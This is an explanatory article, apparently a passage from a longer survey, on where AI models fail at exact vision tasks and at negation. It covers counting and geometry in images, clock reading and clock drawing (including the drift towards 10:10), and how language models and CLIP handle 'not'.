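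Code helped most when the agents could cut out a shape and compare it with others by measurement. It was less reliable when a program first had to separate objects from a realistic background. In one task, the agent had to count the areas enclosed by a network of beads and strands lying on cobblestones. For a connected network with V beads and E strands, Euler's formula gives the number of enclosed areas as E − V + 1. The picture had 68 beads and 77 strands, so the answer was

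77 − 68 + 1 = 10.

The agent used the right formula, but its program confused parts of the network with the stones and found only 56 beads and 67 strands, so the agent got 67 − 56 + 1 = 12.

A person might have noticed the missing beads by comparing the program's output with the picture. The agents often failed to catch such errors because checking the output requires looking closely at the picture, which they were using the program to avoid.

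All three agents scored zero on the five questions about tangled loops, which the human participants always answered correctly. A likely reason is that simple programs find objects by grouping pixels that touch, and the loops touch wherever they cross. To count them, a program has to work out which strand continues where at each crossing, and a single mistake can make it count two loops as one.

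## Reading and drawing exact geometry

AI models have trouble with lines that cross or touch, even in pictures that contain almost nothing else. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) introduced BlindTest, a set of simple questions about plain diagrams of lines, circles and squares. They gave it to four leading models of the time: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

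| Question | Random guessing | Average of the four | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often do two lines cross? | 33% | 57% | 75% |
| Do two circles overlap or touch? | 50% | 87% | 94% |
| Which letter has a red circle around it? | 6% | 79% | 88% |
| How many overlapping circles are there? | 20% | 39% | 66% |
| How many overlapping pentagons? | 20% | 31% | 78% |
| How many nested squares? | 25% | 75% | 92% |
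| How many rows and columns in a grid? | 5% | 47% | 74% |
| How many paths join two stations? | 33% | 49% | 58% |

The researchers assumed that people would score 100%. That is probably close to the truth, though in some pictures the gap between two circles was only a twentieth of their diameter.

The models did much better when the shapes were further apart. Both Claude models counted circles correctly at least 96% of the time once the circles no longer overlapped, so they understood the question and could count that far. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a different problem. It scored 20%, the same as a model that always answered five would score, since equal numbers of pictures contained five, six, seven, eight and nine circles. When it miscounted a picture with more than five circles, it answered five 99.7% of the time. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues attribute this to the Olympic logo, which has five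 rings. If they are right, this is a prior override, as when models say a five-legged dog has four legs.

The researchers trained linear probes on the vision encoders of two small open models, Phi-3.5 and the smallest LLaVA-OneVision, to find out whether the encoder loses information about the gap between two circles. The probes were at least 99.5% accurate on whether the circles overlap and on how many times the lines cross. Phi-3.5 itself scored 73% on the circles, and its 33% on the lines was no better than guessing. The probes did just as well on the vectors that the language model receives, so in these two tasks the error arises after the encoder.

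As with the counting probes, this shows that the information is present, but not that the language model has learned to use it. The probes were trained on thousands of pictures of this kind. A probe trained only on widely separated or heavily overlapping circles did poorly when the circles were close together. A language model that has mostly seen easy cases may have the same weakness.

More reasoning didn't help at the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 72.8% on BlindTest, and the version that writes a chain of thought averaged 71.6%. Its chain of thought misdescribed the picture from the start.

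Researchers still use these questions. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) includes four of the seven tasks. Wizwand's leaderboard *Vision Reasoning on Tunnel Vision, BabyVision, and TRACER-Bench* combines three newer tests of simple vision. In May 2026 it listed scores of 98.3 for people, 61.8 for GPT-5.2 and 56.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A combined score doesn't show which kinds of question caused the errors, but the gap between people and models was still large two years after BlindTest.

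### Counting the sides of a polygon

Models can misread even a single shape on a blank background. In *Forgotten Polygons*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models to name regular polygons with three to eight sides and count their sides. Most models were nearly perfect on triangles and squares. On heptagons (seven sides), ten of the 13 gave the right name at most 1% of the time and the right number of sides at most 10% of the time.

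Of the other three, Qwen2-VL named 14% of the heptagons and counted the sides of 3% correctly, and for Molmo the figures were 55% and 51%. GPT-4o did best, naming 92%, but it gave the right number of sides for only 58%. All 13 models answered correctly when asked in words alone how many sides a heptagon has. So GPT-4o could usually have answered "seven" by recognising the shape and recalling the fact, without counting, but it often didn't.

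Rudman and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the vision encoders, which they call "shape-blind". They took the encoder's vector for each picture and looked at the 20 most similar vectors. In LLaVA-OneVision, 99% of the vectors most similar to a triangle's also came from triangles, but only 41% of those most similar to a heptagon's came from heptagons. Most of the rest came from hexagons or octagons.

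The two methods measure different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the BlindTest probes. The pictures also differed in colour, size and rotation, and two pictures can be neighbours because they match in those respects. The number of sides could still be readable along some direction that has little effect on overall similarity. Even 41% is well above the 17% expected by chance if the six shapes were equally common. A linear probe for the number of sides would test more directly whether the encoder loses it.

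When the corners of an irregular polygon were labeled with letters and the prompt told GPT-4o to refer to them, its accuracy at counting sides rose from 7% to 93%. The model could then count the letters, which is much easier than following an outline. Words had a similar effect on the grids in BlindTest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted the rows and columns correctly in 60% of empty grids and 89% of grids with a word in each cell. These results are useful to anyone who prepares diagrams for a model, but they don't show that either model became better at seeing edges.

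### Reading a clock

Reading a clock requires a model to judge two angles and combine them. Alek Safar released ClockBench, the best-known test of this, in September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, Safar made 36 designs of clock face, with different numerals, orientations, mirrored layouts and colourful backgrounds. Five clocks of each design give 180 clocks, and four questions about each give 720 questions. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* lists the four kinds. A model has to

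- decide whether the clock shows a valid time and, if so, read it,
- add or subtract an amount of time,
- turn one of the hands by a given angle, and
- convert the time from New York to another time zone.

Safar tested five people and 11 models from six companies. The people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly, and the best model read 13.3%, or 24 of the 180. Scores have risen quickly since then. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 50.6% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 66.7%, or 120 clocks, by September. Safar has also rerun and expanded the test, which raised the human baseline to 90.7%. The changes make the scores slightly less comparable, but they can't account for a fivefold increase.

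Illingworth argues that developers could close the gap once a benchmark had drawn attention to it, because a clock face has a right answer and anyone can generate as many labelled examples as they like. The full set of ClockBench pictures is private, so models are unlikely to have memorised the answers, but developers may have trained them on other clocks. Such training doesn't always carry over to new kinds of picture. *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* (2025) examined models before and after fine-tuning on clocks. According to Stanford HAI, 5,000 synthetic clock pictures made them better at familiar styles but not at real photos, distorted dials or thinner hands. Part of the rise in ClockBench scores may therefore reflect skill with clocks rather than a general improvement in judging angles.

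On an earlier version of ClockBench's leaderboard, Qwen 3-VL and GPT-5 both scored lower with more reasoning. Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4% in its ordinary version and 14.4% in its "thinking" version. GPT-5's chat version scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 11.1%. One explanation offered on the page is that reading clocks may require reasoning about the picture itself, which models can't do well in text. But GPT-5.4 took the lead in March at a high reasoning setting, so extra reasoning evidently doesn't necessarily lower scores.

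Models also make much larger errors than people. When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, compared with about one to three hours for models. A model can be an hour off by slightly misjudging one hand. At 6:50 the hour hand is almost at the 7, and a model that takes the nearest number as the hour will answer 7:50.

Models also misread other dials. In an example from *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), GPT-5 read an ammeter showing 20 amperes as 26. The same study found that many models tend to answer "10:10" for clocks whatever time they show, probably because watches in advertisements usually show that time. The researchers therefore included few clocks showing 10:10, since a model could get those right without reading the clock.

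### What swapped hands reveal

The two hands of a clock are not independent. If h is the hour and m the number of minutes, and angles run clockwise from the 12, then

minute hand = 6m degrees, hour hand = 30h + m/2 degrees.

At 10:10 the minute hand is at 60 degrees and the hour hand is at 305. The hour hand moves half a degree per minute, so after ten minutes it is 5 degrees past the 10, which is at 300 degrees.

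Suppose a model confuses the clock's two hands, taking the one at 60 degrees for the hour hand and the one at 305 degrees for the minute hand. The minute hand would then show nearly 51 minutes past, so the hour hand should be about 25 degrees past a number, but it points exactly at the 2. If the model answers 2:51, the hour hand is therefore about 25 degrees from where it should be. The best swapped reading is 1:51, which would put the hour hand at about 55 degrees, still almost 5 degrees off, and only 10:10 fits both hands exactly.

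*It's About Time* (2021), which presents a specialised clock-reading network, reports that the network read 10:31 as 6:51 on a clock with hands of similar length. It mistook the minute hand, just past the 6, for the hour hand, which at 6:51 should have been close to the 7. People can tell such hands apart by checking whether the hour hand's position between two numbers matches the minutes. The network's answer shows that it didn't apply this check here.

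Applying the rule requires measuring angles precisely, however. The valid positions of the hour hand for a given minute are 30 degrees apart, so any hand is within 15 degrees of one of them. Across all times of day, the best reading with the hands swapped misses by only 7.5 degrees on average, and a model has to judge angles more precisely than that to reject it.

In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, when the model told the hands apart on ordinary clocks, its average error before fine-tuning was 2.4 degrees for the hour hand and 1.6 degrees for the minute hand. These errors suggest that its readings were precise enough to rule out most swaps of the two hands. On clocks with modified hands, the errors were 7.3 and 5.8 degrees, which are often too large to rule out a swap.

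When the model confused the hands on those modified clocks, its errors jumped to 84 degrees for the hour hand and 81 for the minute hand. Stanford HAI interprets this pattern as a loss of the ability to judge direction. But the model may have read both angles correctly and only mixed up which hand was which. Two unrelated directions are 90 degrees apart on average, so a swap alone could explain nearly all of the jump.

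### A triangle that looks right

Drawing reverses the problem, because the model now has to turn a description into exact positions. Euclid's construction of an equilateral triangle shows how demanding that can be:

1. Draw a base of length one from A = (0, 0) to B = (1, 0).
2. With a compass, draw a circle around A that passes through B, and another around B that passes through A.
3. Join A and B to the point C where the circles cross above the base.

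C lies at distance one from both A and B, so its coordinates satisfy

x² + y² = 1 and (x − 1)² + y² = 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives x = 0.5, and then y = √0.75, or about 0.866.

With C at (0.5, 0.9), the triangle fails the only requirement, which was to be equilateral. The two sloping sides are 1.03 long instead of 1, and the angles at the base are 61 degrees instead of 60. The picture would still look fine to most people, because the top corner is only 17 pixels too high when the base is 500 pixels wide.

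An image generator has no step in which it would discover this. Diffusion models, such as the open Stable Diffusion family, start from random noise and remove some of it in each of a few dozen steps until a picture appears. During training, a program adds noise ε to a picture, and the model predicts that noise from the noisy version z_t, the step t and an encoding c of the caption. Training reduces the squared error

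‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²,

where ε_θ is the model's prediction. The error covers the whole picture (or a compressed version of it), and nothing in it refers separately to equal sides or the time on a clock. A clock hand 150 pixels long and 5 pixels wide covers about 0.3% of a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. Putting the hand at the wrong angle therefore costs the model little, provided that everything else looks like a photo.

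A requested number of objects is also an exact condition. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which generators needed special counting mechanisms to produce an exact number. Generators seem able to produce very small numbers of objects, though. In the pilot for *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026), a study of clock pictures, every prompt asked for three clocks, and only four of 156 images had four clocks instead.

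### Why clocks drift towards 10:10

The hands on those clocks were a much bigger problem than their number. Watch advertisements have shown 10:10 for decades, and psychologists have found that people respond more positively to watches set to that time. Image generators presumably learned to draw 10:10 from such pictures, although Cazzaniga didn't trace this in the training data.

Cazzaniga ran the main test in October 2026. Each image had to contain three identical clocks, showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. The prompts described the clocks in the same way but gave the times differently. One version gave them in digits. Another described where each hand points, for example "seven twelfths of the way from the 2 to the 3". A third added a plain drawing of three dials with the hands in the right places, which a script had produced. There was also a version with no times at all. The results for 20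 current generators were:

| How the prompt gives the time | All three right | All three right, stricter limits | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | – | – | 69% |
| In digits | 34% | 19% | 21% |
| Hands described in words | 30% | 17% | 18% |
| Words and a drawing | 75% | 69% | 2% |

Two of the generators don't accept such a drawing, so the last row covers the other 18. For those 18, adding the drawing raised the share of fully correct images by 37 percentage points over digits alone (95% confidence interval: 28 to 45).

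The column with stricter limits matters because the normal limits don't test whether the hour hand's position matches the minutes. They accept an hour hand up to 18 degrees off. At 2:35 the hour hand should be 17.5 degrees past the 2, so a hand that points straight at the 2 still counts as correct. The stricter limits allow only 9 degrees, and nearly half of the images that were correct with digits then fail. Some of them probably fail because the hour hand wasn't moved to account for the minutes, but the stricter limits also allow less error in the minute hand.

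Accuracy varied widely between generators. GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst drew all three clock times correctly in every image, even from digits alone, so models that generate pixels can draw exact times. Eleven of the 20 generators got none of their nine images right from digits. Three of those eleven, Flux.2 Pro, Flux.2 Max and MAI Image 2.5, set every clock to 10:10, whether the prompt gave digits, described the hands or gave no time.

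MAI Image 2.5 then got all nine images right with the drawing. It could evidently draw times other than 10:10, but the written request had no effect on the hands. In a few images from the pilot, the requested time appeared as text on the clock while the hands stayed at 10:10. One had 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 printed in the date windows. The generator had reproduced the digits but not converted them into angles for the hands, so it drew its usual clock.

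Cazzaniga used AI models to read the clocks, which could bias the readings if those models also tend to answer 10:10. But the models reported the position of each hand, not just the time, and they read only 5% of clocks as 10:10 when the prompt included the drawing. If they habitually answered 10:10, they should have done so there too. The two main readers agreed on 96% of the clocks, though nobody has yet checked a sample of the ones they agreed on.

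The drawing may have helped through its plain style as well as the angles of its hands, since some generators copied both and a simple dial is easier to draw and to read. Testing a drawing without hands would show how much of the gain comes from the style alone.

### Giving the generator the angles

Güzelant and colleagues supplied the angles of the clock hands as numbers instead. They started with Stable Diffusion 2.1, an old model that almost never draws a clock showing the requested time. Across four older open generators, fewer than 1% of clocks had both hands within 6 degrees of the correct position.

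Their method gives each hand a token of its own in the prompt. The embedding of that token comes from a small network whose input describes each angle θ by two numbers,

(sin θ, cos θ).

This avoids a problem with degrees, where 359 and 1 are far apart as numbers but point in almost the same direction. The researchers also had to teach the model which part of the picture each token controls. During much of the training, they let the token for a hand affect only the region around that hand. They later added an exercise that penalised the model for swapping the hands.

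With the full method, 63% to 78% of the clocks had both hands within 6 degrees of the correct position, depending on who read them. Fine-tuning the same generator on the same pictures, but with the time written as text, gave a share below 1%, so more pictures of correctly labelled clocks were not enough. Accuracy depended heavily on how the angle entered the model and on its link to the right region. By GPT-5.6's readings, accuracy was 72% with the full method, 0.2% when the angles entered as plain numbers, and 9% without the training on regions.

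These readings are uncertain because GPT-5.6 isn't a reliable clock reader. It rated 72% of the clocks correct for quarter-hours, but only 51% for less regular times. The specialised network from *It's About Time* rated 78% correct in both cases. Either the generator draws irregular times less accurately, or GPT-5.6 reads them less accurately. Three people also read some of the images and rated 75% correct, but they only checked quarter-hours, so their answers can't show which explanation is right.

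Drawing a requested fraction of a pizza is the same problem with a single angle. If the slice starts at 12 o'clock, a fraction f ends at 360f degrees, so a quarter ends at 90 degrees. The four older generators came within ten percentage points of the requested fraction about 20% of the time, roughly as often as random fractions would. They mostly drew a whole pizza or an ordinary slice, and the fractions they drew were almost uncorrelated with those requested. The new method came within ten percentage points 89.5% of the time.

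An angle of 0 degrees and one of 360 have the same sine and cosine, so the model receives identical numbers for an empty plate and a whole pizza. Because of this encoding, the model sometimes drew a thin slice when the researchers requested a whole pizza. Adding f itself as a third number allowed the model to draw whole pizzas, but it then drew very small slices too large.

### Drawing with code

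A model that can write programs can describe a figure in a drawing language and have ordinary software render it, instead of placing the pixels itself. How exact the figure is depends on what the program specifies, as the triangle shows.

In SVG, a common format for web graphics, the simplest way to draw an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1 is to list its three corners. If the model writes (0.5, 0.866) for the top one, the sloping sides are 0.99998 long, which is close enough for any screen. But the model has to work out the 0.866. If it writes 0.9, the software will accurately draw a triangle whose sloping sides are too long.

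In TikZ, a drawing language for scientific documents, or GeoGebra, a geometry program for schools, the model can write the construction instead. It defines two circles and specifies the point where they cross, and the software computes that point, so the model doesn't have to supply the number 0.866. In GeoGebra the sides also stay equal when someone drags one end of the base, because the program stores how the points depend on each other.

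A symbolic geometry engine uses only the stated relations between points, lines and circles. Suppose a circle around A passes through B, a circle around B passes through A, and the two circles meet at C. AC equals AB because both are radii of the first circle, and BC equals AB because both are radii of the second, so all three sides of the triangle are equal. This proof holds at any size, whereas measuring a picture can only show that the sides are equal within some margin. The engine still needs a correct statement of the problem. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but Stanford HAI notes that experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language.

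Code also makes mistakes easier to find. If a model writes a clock program that puts the hour hand at 300 degrees for 10:10, the error is there in the text, and a one-line check can catch it:

hour hand = 30 × 10 + 10/2 = 305.

With a finished photo of a clock, someone first has to estimate the angle from the picture, which introduces errors.

The best evidence for this approach comes from experiments that combine it with image generation. In Cazzaniga's test, a script computed the angles and made the drawing, and the generators only had to transfer those angles to a realistic scene. Güzelant and colleagues made their training pictures in a similar way. They extracted the edges from clocks that a program had drawn with known angles, then had an image generator fill in realistic materials and lighting along those edges. Neither experiment has one model draw the same figure both in code and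 in pixels, so we don't know how large the advantage is for a given model.

Image generators can also make mistakes when they turn a correct drawing into a realistic picture. Even with the correct drawing attached, Nano Banana Pro got one of nine images right on one of the two platforms Cazzaniga used, and eight of 18 on the other. Krea 2 got none of its nine right. Someone who needs an exact diagram can use the program's output directly, but a realistic picture of a clock in a kitchen still requires an image generator.

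## Understanding negation in text and images

The word "not" is a small addition to a question, but it can reverse the right answer. A model that relies mainly on the other words will then answer as if "not" were absent.

*Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (Cai, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) traces the problem to two studies from 2020, one by Allyson Ettinger and one by Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze. Both tested models such as BERT, which fill in missing words, and found that the models often failed to distinguish negated statements from ordinary ones. Kassner and Schütze used pairs such as "Birds can ..." and "Birds cannot ...". A model that completes both with "fly" has learned to associate birds with flying, but not how "cannot" changes the meaning of the sentence.

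### Why larger models first did worse

Making models larger did not help at first. *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022) tested models on instructions not to do something, and found that increasing their size was an inefficient way to improve results. Models trained to follow instructions did only slightly better. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Truong and colleagues, who ran GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six negation benchmarks. Larger models were no more sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and were sometimes less sensitive. Only training models to follow instructions eased the problem.

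Other studies from 2022 and 2023 found U-shaped curves, in which accuracy first falls as models grow and then recovers. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *NegVQA*, explain such a curve as the combination of two skills that models acquire at different sizes. The ability to answer the ordinary question improves steadily as models grow, while the ability to take the negation into account stays poor over a wide range of sizes and then improves quickly.

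A little arithmetic shows how this produces a U. Suppose a question has two possible answers. Let a be the chance that the model answers the ordinary version correctly, and r the chance that it respects the word "not". If it ignores the word, it gives its answer to the ordinary question, which is right for the negated version only when it was wrong for the ordinary one. So

accuracy on the negated question = r a + (1 − r)(1 − a).

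With made-up values for three models, this gives:

| Model | Ordinary question (a) | Respects "not" (r) | Negated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 55% | 10% | 46% |
| Medium | 90% | 10% | 18% |
| Large | 95% | 90% | 86% |

The medium model handles "not" at least as well as the small one. It scores lower because it has learned more, and as long as r is below one half, extra knowledge leads to more wrong answers. An inverse scaling curve therefore doesn't show that larger models handle negation less well, and it is little help in predicting how still larger models will perform.

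### How recent language models respond to "not"

The problem persists in larger models. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent open and closed models repeat their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases when a question is negated. Asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", for example, a model may answer "Madrid". Almost any other answer would have been right, so this is a clear case of prior override. But people rarely ask such odd questions, and the rate may be lower for negation in ordinary requests.

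Models that answer negated prompts wrongly still react to the negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compared the scores that models give to two candidate answers, with and without a negation in the prompt. Most models were nearly perfect on the ordinary prompts, and all were significantly worse on the negated ones, but the negation consistently shifted the scores in the right direction. For instance, "Madrid" might be 100 times as likely as "Paris" in the ordinary prompt and only three times as likely after "not", so the model would still answer "Madrid".

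Negation changes the models' output probabilities, but too little to change their top answer. The paper concludes instead that models react internally but the change does not show at the output. That seems slightly off, because the paper measures the reaction from the output probabilities.

Yoon and colleagues traced this behaviour to attention heads and MLP neurons that together suppress retrieval of the original answer and promote a default alternative from the same category, such as "Paris" among capitals. People seem instead to use the original answer to decide what to exclude. The researchers then designed a training objective that requires a larger shift when the model was more confident of its original answer. In the example above, "not" cut the ratio by a factor of about 33, which would have been enough if "Madrid" had started out only ten times as likely as "Paris". The training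 reduced negation failures and damaged the model's general abilities less than standard fine-tuning did.

### Scope, prefixes and double negatives

A model must also work out the scope of a negation, which is the part of the sentence it applies to. In "The dog that isn't barking is brown", the negation applies to the barking but not to the colour. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) separates two tasks, finding the negating word and marking the words it affects. It also has models give the scope in four formats, such as putting brackets around it or giving only its last word. Using several formats is sensible because a model could recognise the scope but bracket it incorrectly.

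A small specialised model can find the scope of a negation fairly well in short picture captions. In *Negation Through Affirmation*, Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained one with about two million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a typical language model has. They tested two versions on 344 hand-marked captions. The one with the higher F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct span, scored 92% and matched the span exactly 71% of the time. The standard grammar parser spaCy scored 86% and 45%. However, captions like "a kitchen with no toaster" are much simpler than a legal contract.

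The form of the negation matters too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found very different accuracy depending on whether a sentence used the word "not" or a negative prefix, even when the meaning was identical. It also summarises a 2026 audit by Elkins and Chun of models' ethical decisions, in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation.

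Double negatives are hard to test because a model can ignore both and still get the right answer. Given "It is not impossible that the shop is open", such a model would correctly conclude that the shop may be open. A good test has to mix sentences with one, two and three negatives, so that a model that ignores them gets some wrong. This is the parity task from the theory of counting, since the answer depends on whether the number of negatives is odd. Real sentences contain so few negatives that models' limits on long inputs shouldn't matter, and a failure would more likely come from habits learned in training.

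Negation also makes it harder for models to check facts. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim rewrote existing hallucination-detection tests with negated expressions and found that models struggled to recognise which statements were hallucinated.

### Telling a model what not to do

An instruction such as "do not use the word raspberries" also has the drawback of putting the forbidden word in the prompt. *Revealing the Unwritten* (2023) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that was asked to name a type of red berry that grows on small green bushes. Without the ban, its most likely answers included cranberries and strawberries, but not raspberries. When it was told not to use the word "raspberries", that became its top answer.

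The example is a single prompt to a small model, but the effect has not disappeared. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why negative constraints backfire, distinguishes understanding an instruction from complying with it. Its models could partly suppress a forbidden word and still use it. The paper takes the partial suppression as evidence that they had understood the ban. This resembles the "Madrid" example, where there was a push against the usual answer, but it was too weak.

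Wording also affects how well models follow negative instructions. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compared direct negation, complex negation, and instructions to avoid or exclude something. Compliance differed between these forms even though the target and the program that checked it stayed the same. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Rezaei and Blanco, in which rephrasing negated inputs affirmatively could improve performance. Someone who wants an answer without bullet points may therefore get better results by asking for "plain paragraphs". Kelly and colleagues' *Humanity's First Exam* also includes questions with negative instructions, so the best models of late 2026 still need some improvement on them.

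### Training on text that carries a denial

Negation could also matter during training. If a developer trains a model on documents that contain a false claim, but labels those documents as false, the model might learn that the claim is false, or it might learn the claim as if it were true.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how deeply models absorb false claims. They generated 40,000 documents that treated a claim as true, mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. After training on the claim that people usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is about 350°F), the model used 450°F when it wrote code for a smart oven. Across 24 claims, the models mostly stuck to what they had learned, both during four rounds of debate with another model and when the prompt stated that their training had included something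 false and told them to reason from first principles. They easily gave up only the most blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

Labelling the training documents as false lowered the model's belief only in these blatantly false claims. Belief in the others probably persisted because training still rewards the model for predicting the hundreds of tokens about baking at 450°F that follow the label. The label changes the meaning of the whole document but hardly changes which words come next. For the claim about gravity, the model already had plenty of knowledge to support the label.

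This test attached labels to documents that otherwise assert a claim. Documents that deny the claim throughout, with sentences such as "Cakes do not bake well at 450°F", would give the model different words to predict and might teach it something different.

### How similarity search loses the "no"

Models that match pictures with text have a more basic problem with negation. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and which many image search systems and vision-language models use as a component. CLIP has one encoder for pictures and one for text, and each turns its whole input into a single vector, also called an embedding. To judge how well a text t fits a picture v, CLIP computes their cosine similarity,

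cos(t, v) = t·v / (|t| |v|).

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

CLIP learns its embeddings by contrastive training. It receives a batch of pictures with their captions, and for each picture i, training reduces

−log [ exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ],

where s_ij is the similarity between picture i and caption j, and τ sets how sharply the model distinguishes between similarities. A matching term for each caption does the same with the pictures. The effect is to pull each picture towards its own caption and away from the others in the batch. Most batches contain very different captions, so words like "dog" and "beach" are usually enough to identify the right one. The model rarely needs "no" or "without".

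A small example shows what goes wrong. Let dog = (1, 0) and cat = (0, 1). A picture of a dog alone has the vector (1, 0), and a picture of both animals points along (1, 1). The user searches for "a dog, no cat". The table gives the similarity of each picture to three possible vectors for this query:

| Vector for "a dog, no cat" | Picture of both | Dog alone |
|---|---|---|
| dog + cat = (1, 1) | 1 | 0.71 |
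| dog = (1, 0) | 0.71 | 1 |
| dog − cat = (1, −1) | 0 | 0.71 |

If the encoder adds up the animals in the query and ignores the "no", the picture of both animals ranks first, even though the user wanted to exclude one of them. Subtracting the cat reverses the order. In this example, leaving out the cat also puts the right picture first, but by a smaller margin.

Real CLIP embeddings come close to the first row. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, tested CLIP on COCO, a large collection of everyday photos with labelled objects. When a query combined two objects, the part of the text vector that the objects account for gave both nearly equal weight, whatever words connected them. Queries like "a dog" and "no dog" ranked the photos almost identically, with a correlation of 0.94. When a query asked for neither of two objects, the photos without either object did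 not have the highest average score for any pair of objects.

### NegBench

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a larger test of how well models understand negation. It has 18 task variations and 79,000 examples from photos, videos and medical images. In some tasks, a model must find pictures that match a description such as "a beach with no people". In others, it is given a picture and must choose which of four captions is right.

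Most CLIP-type models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on the four-choice questions, and the best score was 39%. Increasing CLIP's size from 86 million to 632 million parameters didn't help, and neither did newer designs.

The average combines very different results. On photos from the VOC2007 collection, CLIP answered 82% of questions correctly when the right caption was affirmative, but only 3% when it was purely negative. Random guessing would score much higher than 3%, so CLIP must have systematically favored wrong captions. Suppose the picture shows a dog, and the options include "This image does not include a cat" and "This image does not include a dog". The second caption is false, but it mentions what the picture shows, so CLIP gives it a higher similarity score. Alhamoud and colleagues call this affirmation bias.

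The losses were smaller when the task was to find pictures. Adding a negated statement to COCO captions lowered the share of searches that returned the right picture in the top five by about 7 or 8 percentage points for three standard CLIP models. Most other pictures in the collection differ from the right one in many ways, so a model can often ignore the negation and still succeed. The researchers also generated 10,000 pairs of pictures that differ only in whether one object is present. The drop on these pairs reached 23 points for NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to be more sensitive to word order and composition.

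The medical test used chest X-rays. In the control task, models chose between two named conditions, and in the negation task they chose whether an X-ray did or did not show lung opacity. Accuracy was lower on the negation task, by 15.8 points for BioMedCLIP and 33.2 for CONCH. CONCH is a pathology model, so its result is a weaker guide to how a system specialised for X-rays would perform.

*Bi-MCQ* (Kim and Lee, 2026) provides better evidence on that point because it tested three models built for chest X-rays. It measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen correct case above a randomly chosen incorrect one, where random guessing gives 0.5. With the prompt "There is [disease]", the models scored 0.69 to 0.81 on the main dataset. With "There is no [disease]", they scored 0.24 to 0.43, which means they tended to score this second prompt higher for patients who had the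 disease than for those who didn't. A clinic could avoid this error by asking only whether disease is present and reading a low score as absence.

### What retraining on negated captions achieves

Alhamoud and colleagues next tried to teach CLIP about negation. They used a language model to write about 70 million new captions for existing pictures, and an object detector to check that the objects the captions described as absent were not in the pictures. Some captions came in sets of four, and the researchers trained CLIP to pick the one correct caption in each set.

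Training on all of these captions raised CLIP's accuracy on COCO's four-choice questions from 39.2% to 54.4%, and NegCLIP's from 28.6% to 56.2%. Training CLIP on the original captions of the same pictures lowered its accuracy to 34.7%, so the gain came from the negated captions, not from more training.

The benefit for picture search is less clear. After training without the sets of four, CLIP found the right picture for negated COCO captions in its top five 57.8% of the time, up from 48.0%. But training on the original captions alone raised the rate from 48.0% to 54.5%, about two thirds of the improvement. Adding the sets of four lowered the rate from 57.8% to 51.9%.

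A test by Alshehri and colleagues shows a larger gap. For queries of the form "no X", they measured how often a model scored a photo without the object above a photo with it. The original CLIP did so 11.2% of the time and Alhamoud and colleagues' retrained version 12.7%, where chance is 50%. The retrained model had learned to choose between captions for one picture, the task that made up most of its special training, but had barely learned to choose between pictures for one negated caption.

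### NegVQA and models that write their answers

Vision-language models that answer in text could avoid CLIP's problem, because a language model processes the question word by word. Zhang and colleagues tested 20 of them from seven families on NegVQA, a set of 7,379 two-choice questions. They used GPT-4o to negate existing questions about pictures, charts and documents. "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?", so the option that had been wrong was now right, and vice versa.

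Accuracy fell by 29.7 percentage points on average. The best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, dropped from 92.2% to 72.7%. The researchers answered 89% of a sample of 100 questions correctly, and most of their errors came from a lack of specialist knowledge.

Under the formula for the U-shaped curve, Qwen2-VL-72B's score of 72.7% implies that it interpreted the negation correctly roughly 77% of the time, assuming the negated questions were otherwise as easy for it as the ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues also found the U-shaped curve in their results, most clearly in the Cambrian and VILA model families and on questions about reasoning, documents and charts. They describe it as a hint of a trend, which is fair because each family comes in only a few sizes.

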